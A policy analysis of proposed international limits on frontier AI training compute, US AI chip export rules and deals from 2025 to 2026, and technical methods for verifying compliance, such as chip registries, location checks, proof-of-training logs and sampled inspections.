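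Finke therefore suggests starting with five years of limits, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Scher and colleagues give their agreement no end date. They suggest lifting the limits after several years of success in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also want strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to develop advanced AI.

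Under Scher and colleagues' rules, the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to relax them. Under Finke's rules, a member that wanted to resume training could refuse both the proposed conditions and the extension, then wait for the agreement to end. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will prefer the first arrangement, but a government unsure about the danger would find the second easier to sign.

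Finke also proposes a much shorter notice period of four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. If an outsider has bought enough chips for a run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data center for them, a member should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause at all.

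Finke's estimate suits a limit close to the frontier. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider could put 290 H100s into an existing data center within weeks, so even four months would be too long for his purpose. He acknowledges that construction times could fall if the limit applied to smaller facilities. The 12 months in Scher and colleagues' draft are instead meant to give the remaining members time to make sure the departing state can't build anything dangerous.

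### Would outsiders race ahead?

Critics often object that a halt would hold back careful states while reckless ones overtook them. Scher and colleagues partly agree, estimating that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

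MIRI replies that outsiders could not get the hardware. If the United States, China and their close allies belonged to the coalition, nobody else could make state-of-the-art AI chips, and outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would ban AI services from non-member countries and prosecute their own citizens for helping with forbidden research abroad. They would also offer former AI researchers paid work in safer fields, making them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

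The argument about hardware is strong for later years but weaker at the start. An outside state that already owns 5,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. Members would still be ahead, because they would have the larger models they trained before the halt. The outside state would need about 19 months to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, or less if its algorithms improved, and few of its chips would wear out in that time. The export ban would therefore give the coalition a year or two to persuade the state to join or to stop it by other means.

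MIRI acknowledges that algorithmic progress outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a state with little compute many years. This is plausible, since such a state would have few researchers, little compute for experiments and no new papers from members to copy. Even if its algorithms improved at a third of the pre-halt pace, it would need about 12 or 13 years to cut the compute requirement a hundredfold. A single discovery as important as the transformer would make that much shorter, and the coalition might get little warning.

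The coalition's last resort is force, which is a credible threat against a small state but much less credible against one with nuclear weapons. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea is a poor example because it built the bomb despite sanctions. The NPT has survived such failures, but Scher and colleagues say that one superintelligence built outside their agreement could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

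MIRI's answer is convincing for the many countries that own few chips and depend on trade with the United States or China, but much less so for a nuclear-armed state that has already stockpiled several thousand chips. Few states would fit that second description if the United States and China both joined, but China would if it stayed out, and it could sell its own chips to the others.

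## What the United States has asked of chip buyers since 2025

No government has adopted any of the four proposals. But the United States has set its own conditions on AI chip sales, and its rules and deals since January 2025 are the best evidence of what a supplier asks for in practice. Very few of these conditions are training safeguards. Some are meant to prevent diversion, above all to China. Others concern security, meaning the protection of chips and models against theft and hostile military use, or bring investment to the United States.

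### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in its last week, and companies were to comply from 15 May. The rule sorted the world into three country tiers, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A small group of close allies could buy chips almost freely. Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, still couldn't buy them. Everyone else was in a large middle tier, where the limits depended on the buyer:

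- A company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a license.
- A country could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with the United States.
- A trusted American cloud provider could install up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one of these countries and 25 percent across the whole tier, as long as it kept most of its chips in the United States.

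A foreign company that met strict security standards could go well beyond the national cap, to 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy explain in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are* (2025).

The rule also restricted the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody could store them in an arms-embargoed country, and only companies based in the favored allies could receive them, under strict cybersecurity standards. These limits applied only to who could hold a finished model, so a company in a favored country could train a model of any size without accepting new safety conditions under the rule.

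The doubled cap came closest to the proposed trade, because a government received more chips for accepting American standards. But those standards protected technology from theft and diversion. The rule was meant to keep the largest clusters and the most powerful systems in the United States and a few allied countries, and it treated training there as safe.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which was to apply from 15 May. Chip companies and partner governments had protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). India and Israel had complained about being placed in the middle tier, which also included Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. No agreement clearly offered a way out of that tier, so a government could accept every American standard and still rank below the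 favored allies.

Nobody knows how well the tiers would have worked, because they were withdrawn early. A few days before the withdrawal, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned against replacing them with separate deals for each country. It said officials might give up valuable chips for illusory trade concessions, or be so overwhelmed by negotiations and license applications that they blocked exports by accident.

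### Chips for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

President Trump toured the Gulf in the same week and agreed to large chip sales there. The first phase of the reported Saudi deal allowed Humain, a new state-backed AI company, to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. The administration was reportedly considering sales of more than a million H100-equivalents to G42, an Emirati AI company, by 2027. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that the first phase of the Saudi deal would not threaten the American lead in frontier AI, but that the G42 deal could supply enough chips for the world's largest training cluster.

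Both governments agreed to invest in the United States. The Emirati approvals depended on matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's legal summary *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy were skeptical of such promises because the headline figures often include projects already under way. They wanted security terms instead, including regular reports on where the chips were and a ban on Chinese customers using them remotely to train advanced models. That ban would have restricted training only by Chinese customers.

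In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export licensing, moved the United Arab Emirates to a more favorable country group. It cited the Emirates' military partnership with the United States and commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of American technology. AI chip exports to the Emirates still required licenses, except those to Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies. Other Emirati companies could apply for the same treatment, and BIS would consider their compliance records and American foreign policy, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*.

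The approval of G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days and lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. To stay approved, the companies must either become "U.S. companies" or apply again. Because the benefit comes in installments, G42 must stay on good terms with the US government to keep buying, and the United States can stop sales without proving a violation. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat of refusing future licenses the strongest tool for enforcing such deals, since AI chips last only three to five years. A state that feared a frontier training run in Abu Dhabi could use the same threat to discourage it, but in the published terms its purpose is to keep the companies close to Washington.

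### The draft of March 2026

Early in 2026 American officials considered a system of conditions that would become stricter as the number of chips grew. It would have covered allies too. Reuters saw the draft, and its report, in The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, describes these steps:

| Size of purchase or installation | Condition in the draft |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | A license, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that stops them from being linked into a cluster |
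| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government, as Saudi Arabia had already given |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

The draft did not cover model weights. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the draft could help prevent chip diversion and make the largest clusters more secure. But because the licenses would apply worldwide, he worried that the administration meant to use them as leverage over allies. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules and said they would follow the model of the Gulf deals.

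The anti-clustering software is the condition most relevant to limiting training. A large training run needs many chips that constantly exchange results, while a chatbot can serve thousands of customers from many small groups of chips that work separately. Software that kept those groups small would let a buyer run models but not train the largest ones. However, the draft offered it only for the smallest installations, as a way to avoid needing a license. It was probably meant to stop smugglers from assembling a large cluster out of small purchases.

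The steps did not become the general system for chip exports. BIS's next major rule, issued in November 2026, dropped the worldwide license requirement left over from the Diffusion Rule and returned to controls on particular countries and customers. A buyer in France or Japan therefore does not face the March conditions.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because those countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The text uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed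 the government's term.

The list includes Southeast Asian countries partly because the older controls left a gap. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them in data centers abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that four of the five countries became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in 2025 that controls on Southeast Asia would push smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. Brazil's inclusion fits that prediction but doesn't show that smugglers had moved there.

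The Commerce Secretary may add any other country after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports from them, requiring new licenses or lowering their status in the export control system. If Brazil's government wants the country off the list, it has a reason to stop diversion but no comparable reason to limit Brazilian companies' training runs, because those had nothing to do with the listing.

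Buyers based in the United States don't need the country license, even for data centers in the five countries, if the exporter files monthly reports. A Malaysian company and an American one could therefore build identical data centers in Johor, and only the Malaysian company's chips would need the license. The Malaysian government could do little to change this by adopting better AI rules.

The rule also covers remote access in every country. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. American-owned data centers are not exempt from this part. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which roughly multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs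 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

- one H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800;
- the limit is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch reached a similar figure, about 750. The limit covers such companies' total access at one data center or several linked ones, so splitting a training run between connected sites doesn't avoid it. It is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship without a license as a small order, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

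This control comes closer to a condition on training than anything else the United States has adopted for chip buyers since 2025. BIS says it wants to keep these companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models, which could help their governments with weapons, cyberattacks or espionage. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the control also applies when another company rents the chips to train models for a Chinese customer. If the data center won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about the forbidden use. The control exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as a shop's list of suggested purchases, but not any system that generates text, images or software.

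Officials must therefore care what the chips are computing, but mainly because of who benefits. A Norwegian company could rent 50,000 H100s in Oslo to train a model for itself, and this control wouldn't require it to report the run or test the result. If a Chinese company rented 1,000 of the same chips for a much smaller run, the data center would need a license. BIS will review such applications case by case, so it could ask for safety tests or limits on the run before approving one. That would be a small version of the proposed trade, although the stated reasons for this control have more to do with rival armies and spies than with accidents or losing control of AI.

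Some of the administrative work would still be useful for a training agreement. Data centers will have to find out who owns their customers, and one that has identified everyone renting thousands of chips could also ask what the chips are for. In the week before the rule's release, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

The rule may still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and its authority to issue the rule is uncertain. BIS had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside export controls, and had supported a bill to bring remote access under them, which Congress has not passed. BIS now says that its older rules already required a license if a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power, and it wants companies that broke this requirement to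 report themselves. A data center owner who relied on the earlier advice would have good reason to doubt the next promise about what is allowed.

### Four kinds of condition

The table sorts the main conditions by purpose. Some serve more than one, such as site visits, which could reveal both missing chips and poor security.

| Rule or deal | Diversion | Security | Investment in the United States | Training safeguards |
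|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Caps on chips; licenses; reports by large data center operators | Standards for large data centers; controls on weights above 10²⁶ FLOP | US cloud companies keep most of their chips at home | None; the caps limited the size of clusters outside allied countries |
| Saudi deal, from May 2025 | Government assurances | Government assurances | Promised investment | None published |
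| Emirati deal, from May 2025, and rule of July 2026 | Commitment to prevent diversion; license-free sales only to approved buyers | Commitment to prevent misuse | Matching investment in AI infrastructure | None published |
| Draft of March 2026 | Monitoring by exporters; visits by officials | Government assurances or security guarantees | Investment in data centers for 200,000 chips or more | None directly; anti-clustering software would have limited training at small sites |
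| Rule of November 2026 | Licenses for five countries; checks on customers' ownership; monthly reports | License for large remote access by companies from arms-embargoed countries | None, but US-based buyers avoid the country licenses | None for most developers; some training by or for companies from arms-embargoed countries needs a license |

The last column is nearly empty even though the United States had strong leverage over most of these buyers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought in May 2025 that it probably had more leverage than it would have for years to come. It chose to use that leverage for other things. A president can announce promised investment within days, but voters may never see the harm that a training safeguard prevents. It would also be awkward to demand safeguards from Riyadh or Abu Dhabi while American companies trained larger models without the same obligation,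 which is why the proposals bind suppliers as well.

### How low a cap would have to be

The caps in these rules show why it is difficult for a supplier to replace training safeguards by selling each country too few chips for a dangerous run. At the rate used earlier, an H100 performs about 3.46 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP a day, so 50,000 of them perform 1.73 × 10²⁴ a day and would finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 58 days. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take about eight years.

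| H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | Limit on remote access, November 2026 | 10.6 years | 39 days |
| 1,000 | Smallest installations in the March 2026 draft | 8 years | 29 days |
| 1,700 | Annual purchase without a license, Diffusion Rule | 4.7 years | 17 days |
| 50,000 | Country cap, Diffusion Rule | 58 days | 14 hours |
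| 100,000 | The same cap with a government agreement | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 320,000 | Limit for a vetted foreign company by 2027 | 9 days | 2 hours |
| 1,000,000 | Reported G42 deal | 3 days | 42 minutes |

These training times assume that all the chips work on one training run and that larger clusters are as efficient as smaller ones, so the shortest times are too optimistic. A country's 50,000 chips would also belong to several companies, which would be using them to serve customers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt that a government could easily seize and combine them. But for a run of about two months, the government might only need to rent them.

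The Diffusion Rule's cap would still have served its purpose of keeping most countries far behind the leaders. If frontier runs grew three and a half times a year from 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2024, as Belfield's figures imply, they would reach about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2027. A country with 50,000 H100s would need almost seven years to complete a run of that size. But the cap would not have kept most countries below 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which the same rule restricted a model's weights.

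A country with fewer than about 7,900 H100s could not finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, it would have to hold fewer than 80, or about ten servers. A cap on quantity can therefore replace training safeguards only when it is so low that the chips are hardly worth having, and no government would accept inspectors in return for so few.

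As under Belfield's agreement, small purchases add up. A company that bought 1,700 H100s at the start of each year and ran them continuously would finish 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half years, instead of the 4.7 years needed with only the first 1,700. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that a buyer could also set up several shell companies, each with its own allowance. Ten such companies could together buy 17,000 chips and finish in 170 days. Carnegie suggested an allowance of about 300 H100-equivalents instead, doubling each year for three years as chips improved.

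Anti-clustering technology might work better than a low cap, because it limits how many chips can work together rather than how many a country owns. A state could have 50,000 chips for hospitals, schools and businesses, in groups too small for a large training run. Each group would still need several chips, because the largest models need that many to answer a question. The March draft would have required this technology only in installations below 1,000 chips, which were already too small to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in any useful time. It would have been much more useful in the large clusters that the draft planned to allow in return for investment.

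### The order that cut off Anthropic's users

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted finished models as well. It told Anthropic, an American AI developer, to get licenses before providing Mythos and Fable, its two most advanced models, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone. Businesses and government agencies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). According to a June legal briefing they cite, the department authorized release to specific trusted partners.

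The reported reason for the order was that the models were dangerous. An early version of Anthropic's most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. That may have justified restricting access, but the order applied regardless of what foreign users had done. A hospital network that had kept every rule lost access to the models, and so did users in countries that had been American allies for decades.

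A cut-off of this kind gives buyers no reason to comply, just as nuclear sanctions give a state no reason to comply if it expects them whatever it does. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, "without notice, and without regard to alliances". They suggest that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, keep enough computing power at home to run models, share larger facilities with their neighbors and hold open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) in reserve.

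Each of these except the guarantees would also weaken a future supplier's threat. By the summer of 2026 a reserve of open-weight models was worth having, since a developer can't switch off copies that others hold. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, was clearly weaker than the strongest closed models, but it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for those models. British and American government institutes ran the test, with some of the American models' safeguards switched off.

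The June order also gives buyers a reason to prefer chips to remote access, though a cautious supplier would rather offer remote access. A government that saw access to Mythos end overnight will probably pay more for chips inside its own borders, or demand a written promise that the supplier can cut it off only for specified violations. The United States has published no such promise to the buyers in these deals, and they have little reason to expect one because the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the November list.

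## How compliance with training limits would be checked

A supplier that trades chips for limits on training has to find out where the buyer's declared chips are, what they have computed, and whether the buyer has undeclared chips. Under Chips for Peace, inspectors would also have to know what the finished models can do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier report on verification includes this question too, but inspectors would not need to answer it if the limit were set in FLOP.

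Lower training limits require more thorough checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, while the other four focus on verification and don't specify a limit. At the rate used earlier, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, while one of 10²⁴ takes about 290. Inspectors could therefore miss a few hundred chips without much harm under the higher limit, but that many chips would be enough to violate the lower one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months, so some of its methods would miss a run just above the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

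### Where the declared chips are

Inspectors would start from a registry of chips and their unique IDs, as in Belfield's plan. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and rates a registry as feasible in the near term. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometer generation in 2023, which helps. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the IAEA's methods with what AI inspectors would need. The AI inspectors would have the easier job in one respect, because counting chips involves no measurement error. If an owner has 10,000 chips on record and can show only 9,900, exactly 100 are missing.

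A registry contains only what owners report, so somebody has to inspect the chips. Baker and colleagues describe a chain of custody in which inspectors would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips throughout the chips' lifetimes, possibly with cameras monitoring them between visits. Inspectors would also need each chip to have an ID that nobody can copy onto another chip. These IDs could be based on the tiny manufacturing differences that make every chip unique, though Ansari reports that this needs more research.

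Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center chips in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. Investigators could trace many of them through sales records, but any they missed would be absent from the registry when the agreement began.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. If somebody moved the chip 8,000 kilometers farther from the server, the round trip would take about 80 milliseconds longer. Belfield gives the difference as a "few microseconds", but that would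 correspond to moving the chip a few hundred meters.

A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be far away or the connection may be busy. Cable detours and delays from network equipment also make the distance estimate rougher than the calculation suggests. Measurements from several landmarks narrow down the chip's location.

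Checking a chip's location by how quickly it responds to a server would work well for detecting chips shipped to another continent, but poorly near a border. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds could be anywhere within 200 kilometers, an area that includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, and it can't locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmark servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

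### What the chips computed

Cloud companies already record who rented which chips and for how long, for billing. These records can clear most customers immediately. At the rate used earlier, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, so a customer who rented 100,000 H100-hours can't have used them for a run of that size. But each company has records only for its own customers, and there are no billing records for developers that use their own chips.

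For the remaining large users, inspectors would ask for a declaration of each workload, including the code, the data and the resulting model. They could then estimate the training compute themselves. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, this run would be legal but need approval.

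The declaration may be false, however. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to test it. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each of which depends on the weights before it and on the next portion of data. In his scheme:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and stores a hash, a short string calculated from them. Anyone who later has the weights can confirm that they match the hash, but nobody can work out the weights from the hash alone.
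2. The developer keeps the code, the data and copies of the weights from regular points in the run.
3. Inspectors read the logs of randomly chosen chips and ask the developer to show which declared run each snapshot came from.
4. They pick segments of that run at random, repeat the training from the weights at the start of each segment, and see whether they get approximately the weights recorded at its end.

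The re-run segments show that a declared run is genuine, and the snapshots help detect runs the developer did not declare. If a chip's log contains a hash that matches no declared run, the developer must explain it. The method also needs little compute, since repeating 1 percent of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10²² FLOP, or about 18 days on 16 H100s.

Nobody has proved such a scheme is secure. Ansari says existing versions rely on rules of thumb. Baker and colleagues say a developer might be able to invent records of training that never took place, and that detecting this would require further tests. The logs are also only as reliable as the software on the chip.

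Measurements from outside the chip avoid that dependence. Inspectors could attach meters to the power supply and compare the electricity used with what the declared work should need. If the chips used more, they may also have done undeclared work. Like plutonium accounting, this method has a margin of error. A data center with 10,000 H100s performs about 10²⁵ useful FLOP in 30 days at the rate used earlier. If inspectors can estimate that total only to within 10 percent, they could miss 10²⁴ FLOP every month, which is enough for a whole run at the limit set by Scher and colleagues. The same error would hardly matter if the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP.

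Power readings can also help distinguish training from other work. Ansari reports that software trained on measurements such as power and network use recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Suppose the software is 95 percent accurate on both kinds of job, and a data center runs 1,000 jobs, 20 of which are training. It would flag 19 of the training jobs and 49 of the others. These flags are useful for deciding where to look but much too weak to support an accusation. Nobody has systematically tested the software's accuracy on operators who try to disguise their work.

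Taps on the network cables could record samples of the data that the chips exchange. These samples would give much more detail than a power meter, because inspectors could check the pattern and content of the traffic, which should match the declared job. But taps could capture all the traffic only if manufacturers redesigned equipment right beside the chips. Taps farther away capture less, and encrypted traffic is useless without the key. Training methods that need less communication also weaken this approach. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

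The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A second processor, the guarantee processor, would sit in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. All of the chip's instructions and data would pass through the guarantee processor, so it could count operations and sign a statement such as "this chip contributed 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to an approved run". The guarantee processor could also enforce an agreed limit automatically by stopping the chip when it reached that limit. If somebody opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys or permanently disable the chip.

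Rival governments would have to trust this processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs, suggest an open design in which the engineers justify every choice to reviewers from all sides. If that isn't enough, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would work only when both processors' outputs agreed. They imagine this might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 percent.

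| Method | What the inspector learns | What the operator exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Rental and billing records | Who used how many chips for how long, and so the most they could have trained | Names of customers and size of their projects |
| Power and temperature meters | Roughly how hard the chips worked, and perhaps whether they were training | Little |
| Network taps | Which chips worked together, and whether the traffic fits the declared job | Possibly parts of the model and data |
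| Logged snapshots and re-run segments | Whether the declared run really produced the model, and whether a snapshot belongs to an undeclared run | Weights, code and data, to whoever repeats the training |
| FlexHEG | A signed statement on compute used or rules followed | Only the statement, if the device is secure |

### How many chips to inspect

Several of these methods fail if the operator has tampered with the chips or the devices attached to them. Inspectors can't take apart every chip in a large data center, but they don't have to. If a share f of the chips has been altered, a randomly chosen one is clean with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore:

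1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the chips are altered, 60 inspections give 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95, a 95 percent chance. The number needed hardly depends on the size of the data center, and 60 is enough for 10,000 chips or a million. It depends heavily on how small a share the inspectors want to catch. This is what it means for a data center with 100,000 H100s:

| Altered chips | Share of the total | Inspections for a 95 percent chance | Time these chips need for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time they need for 10²⁶ FLOP |
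|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 percent | 60 | 6 days | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 1 percent | 300 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 percent | 3,000 | 290 days | 80 years |

Sixty inspections would be enough for an agreement aimed at training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but one that bans runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would need thousands, and they would have to be repeated within the year. These figures assume that inspectors always recognize an altered chip. If they recognize only half, the 10²⁶ agreement would need about 120 inspections.

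The same formula applies to re-run training segments and to the production of flexHEGs. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one device in every 1,000, which would include taking detailed images of its circuits. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the tests would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning devices to customers at random, so that nobody could arrange to receive the compromised ones.

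These checks can't detect an undeclared site. Inspectors draw their sample from the list of declared chips, so they will never select a chip that isn't on it, however many inspections they carry out. They could find no violations among 3,000 chips in one building while a second building remains undeclared. The IAEA had this problem in Iraq, where its inspections of declared sites missed undeclared nuclear work.

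### Chips that nobody declared

To find a hidden site, investigators have to start with what its builders need. Chips come from a few factories, and data centers also need specialized power and cooling equipment, so suppliers' records might show deliveries that don't match any declared site. Customs data can reveal unusual trade through third countries. These sources work only while supply is concentrated. If China produced large numbers of AI chips, foreign investigators would depend on China to hand over its own records.

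Satellites can photograph construction, and infrared cameras can detect waste heat, but a training run near the lower limits uses little power. Training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by one estimate that Ansari cites, and used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or roughly what 120 American homes use. Satellites could not detect that power use inside an ordinary office building.

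People working on an AI project may report violations that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts exclude the people who built and maintained the data centers. If each GPT-4 contributor had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one would do so. A government running a secret project would use fewer people and choose them for loyalty, so the real chance could be far lower. It will also fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

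Baker and colleagues would therefore make it easier for staff to report violations, through regular private meetings with inspectors, rewards, and a way to report anonymously. Inspectors could also interview staff using a short list of agreed questions and look for contradictions in their answers. Neither measure needs new technology, and both would make tampering with the technical checks riskier, because staff who took part or knew about it could reveal it.

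National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from governments rather than through its own work. Smaller members would benefit from this if the agreement included both the United States and China, because a country with no spies in either could assume that each was watching the other closely. But an agency may refuse to show its evidence, and a government has good reason to doubt an accusation that a rival makes without evidence.

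Investigators also have to find the site in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two rival countries that pause frontier AI while their computing power keeps growing. If one breaks the pause later, it has more compute, so its secret project takes less time to reach the frozen frontier and the other country has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the two can sustain cooperation only through month 18.9. That figure is specific to the example, but the mechanism seems general. An agreement that allows chip production to continue needs monitoring that can detect violations faster every year. Scher and colleagues would let their council cap chip output, which would make the response time shrink more slowly.

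### What is ready

In April 2026, Ansari sorted his 20 mechanisms into four groups, from those governments could deploy now to those that are speculative. The ratings reflect his own reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further along than they have said. The table combines his ratings with what Baker and colleagues report. "In use" means used for some purpose, such as billing or export control.

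| Question | In use | Prototyped, or needing only engineering work | Only designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the declared chips? | Physical inspection; analysis of trade data | Chip registry; delay-based location checks in software | Location hardware that resists serious tampering |
| What did they compute? | Rental records; power meters; recognition of training in cooperative data centers | Confidential computing on some AI chips; signed records of how a model was made, in a limited version | Proof of training for frontier runs; tamper-resistant FLOP counters; flexHEGs; approval of each run by several governments |
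| Are there undeclared chips? | Intelligence; satellite images | Whistleblower programs, which exist in other fields | Servers that refuse any work without approval |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature. He found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking the training compute that developers report, so existing rules rely on trust.

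The H100's hardware is still far from adequate for these checks. The chip already counts the operations it performs, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and software on the machine can access them. It also supports confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area that even the chip's owner can't read. In a pilot with Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute used this kind of technology to run safety tests on a model confidentially. But according to the work Ansari cites, the protection didn't extend to jobs spread over many chips, which include every frontier training run.

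Such protections also have a poor record against determined attackers. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in this type of security hardware from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers can't fix some such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The largest study is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including rapid algorithmic progress and training spread across many small sites. Ansari is less hopeful, citing an estimate that developing new features inside AI chips would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough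 chips have them.

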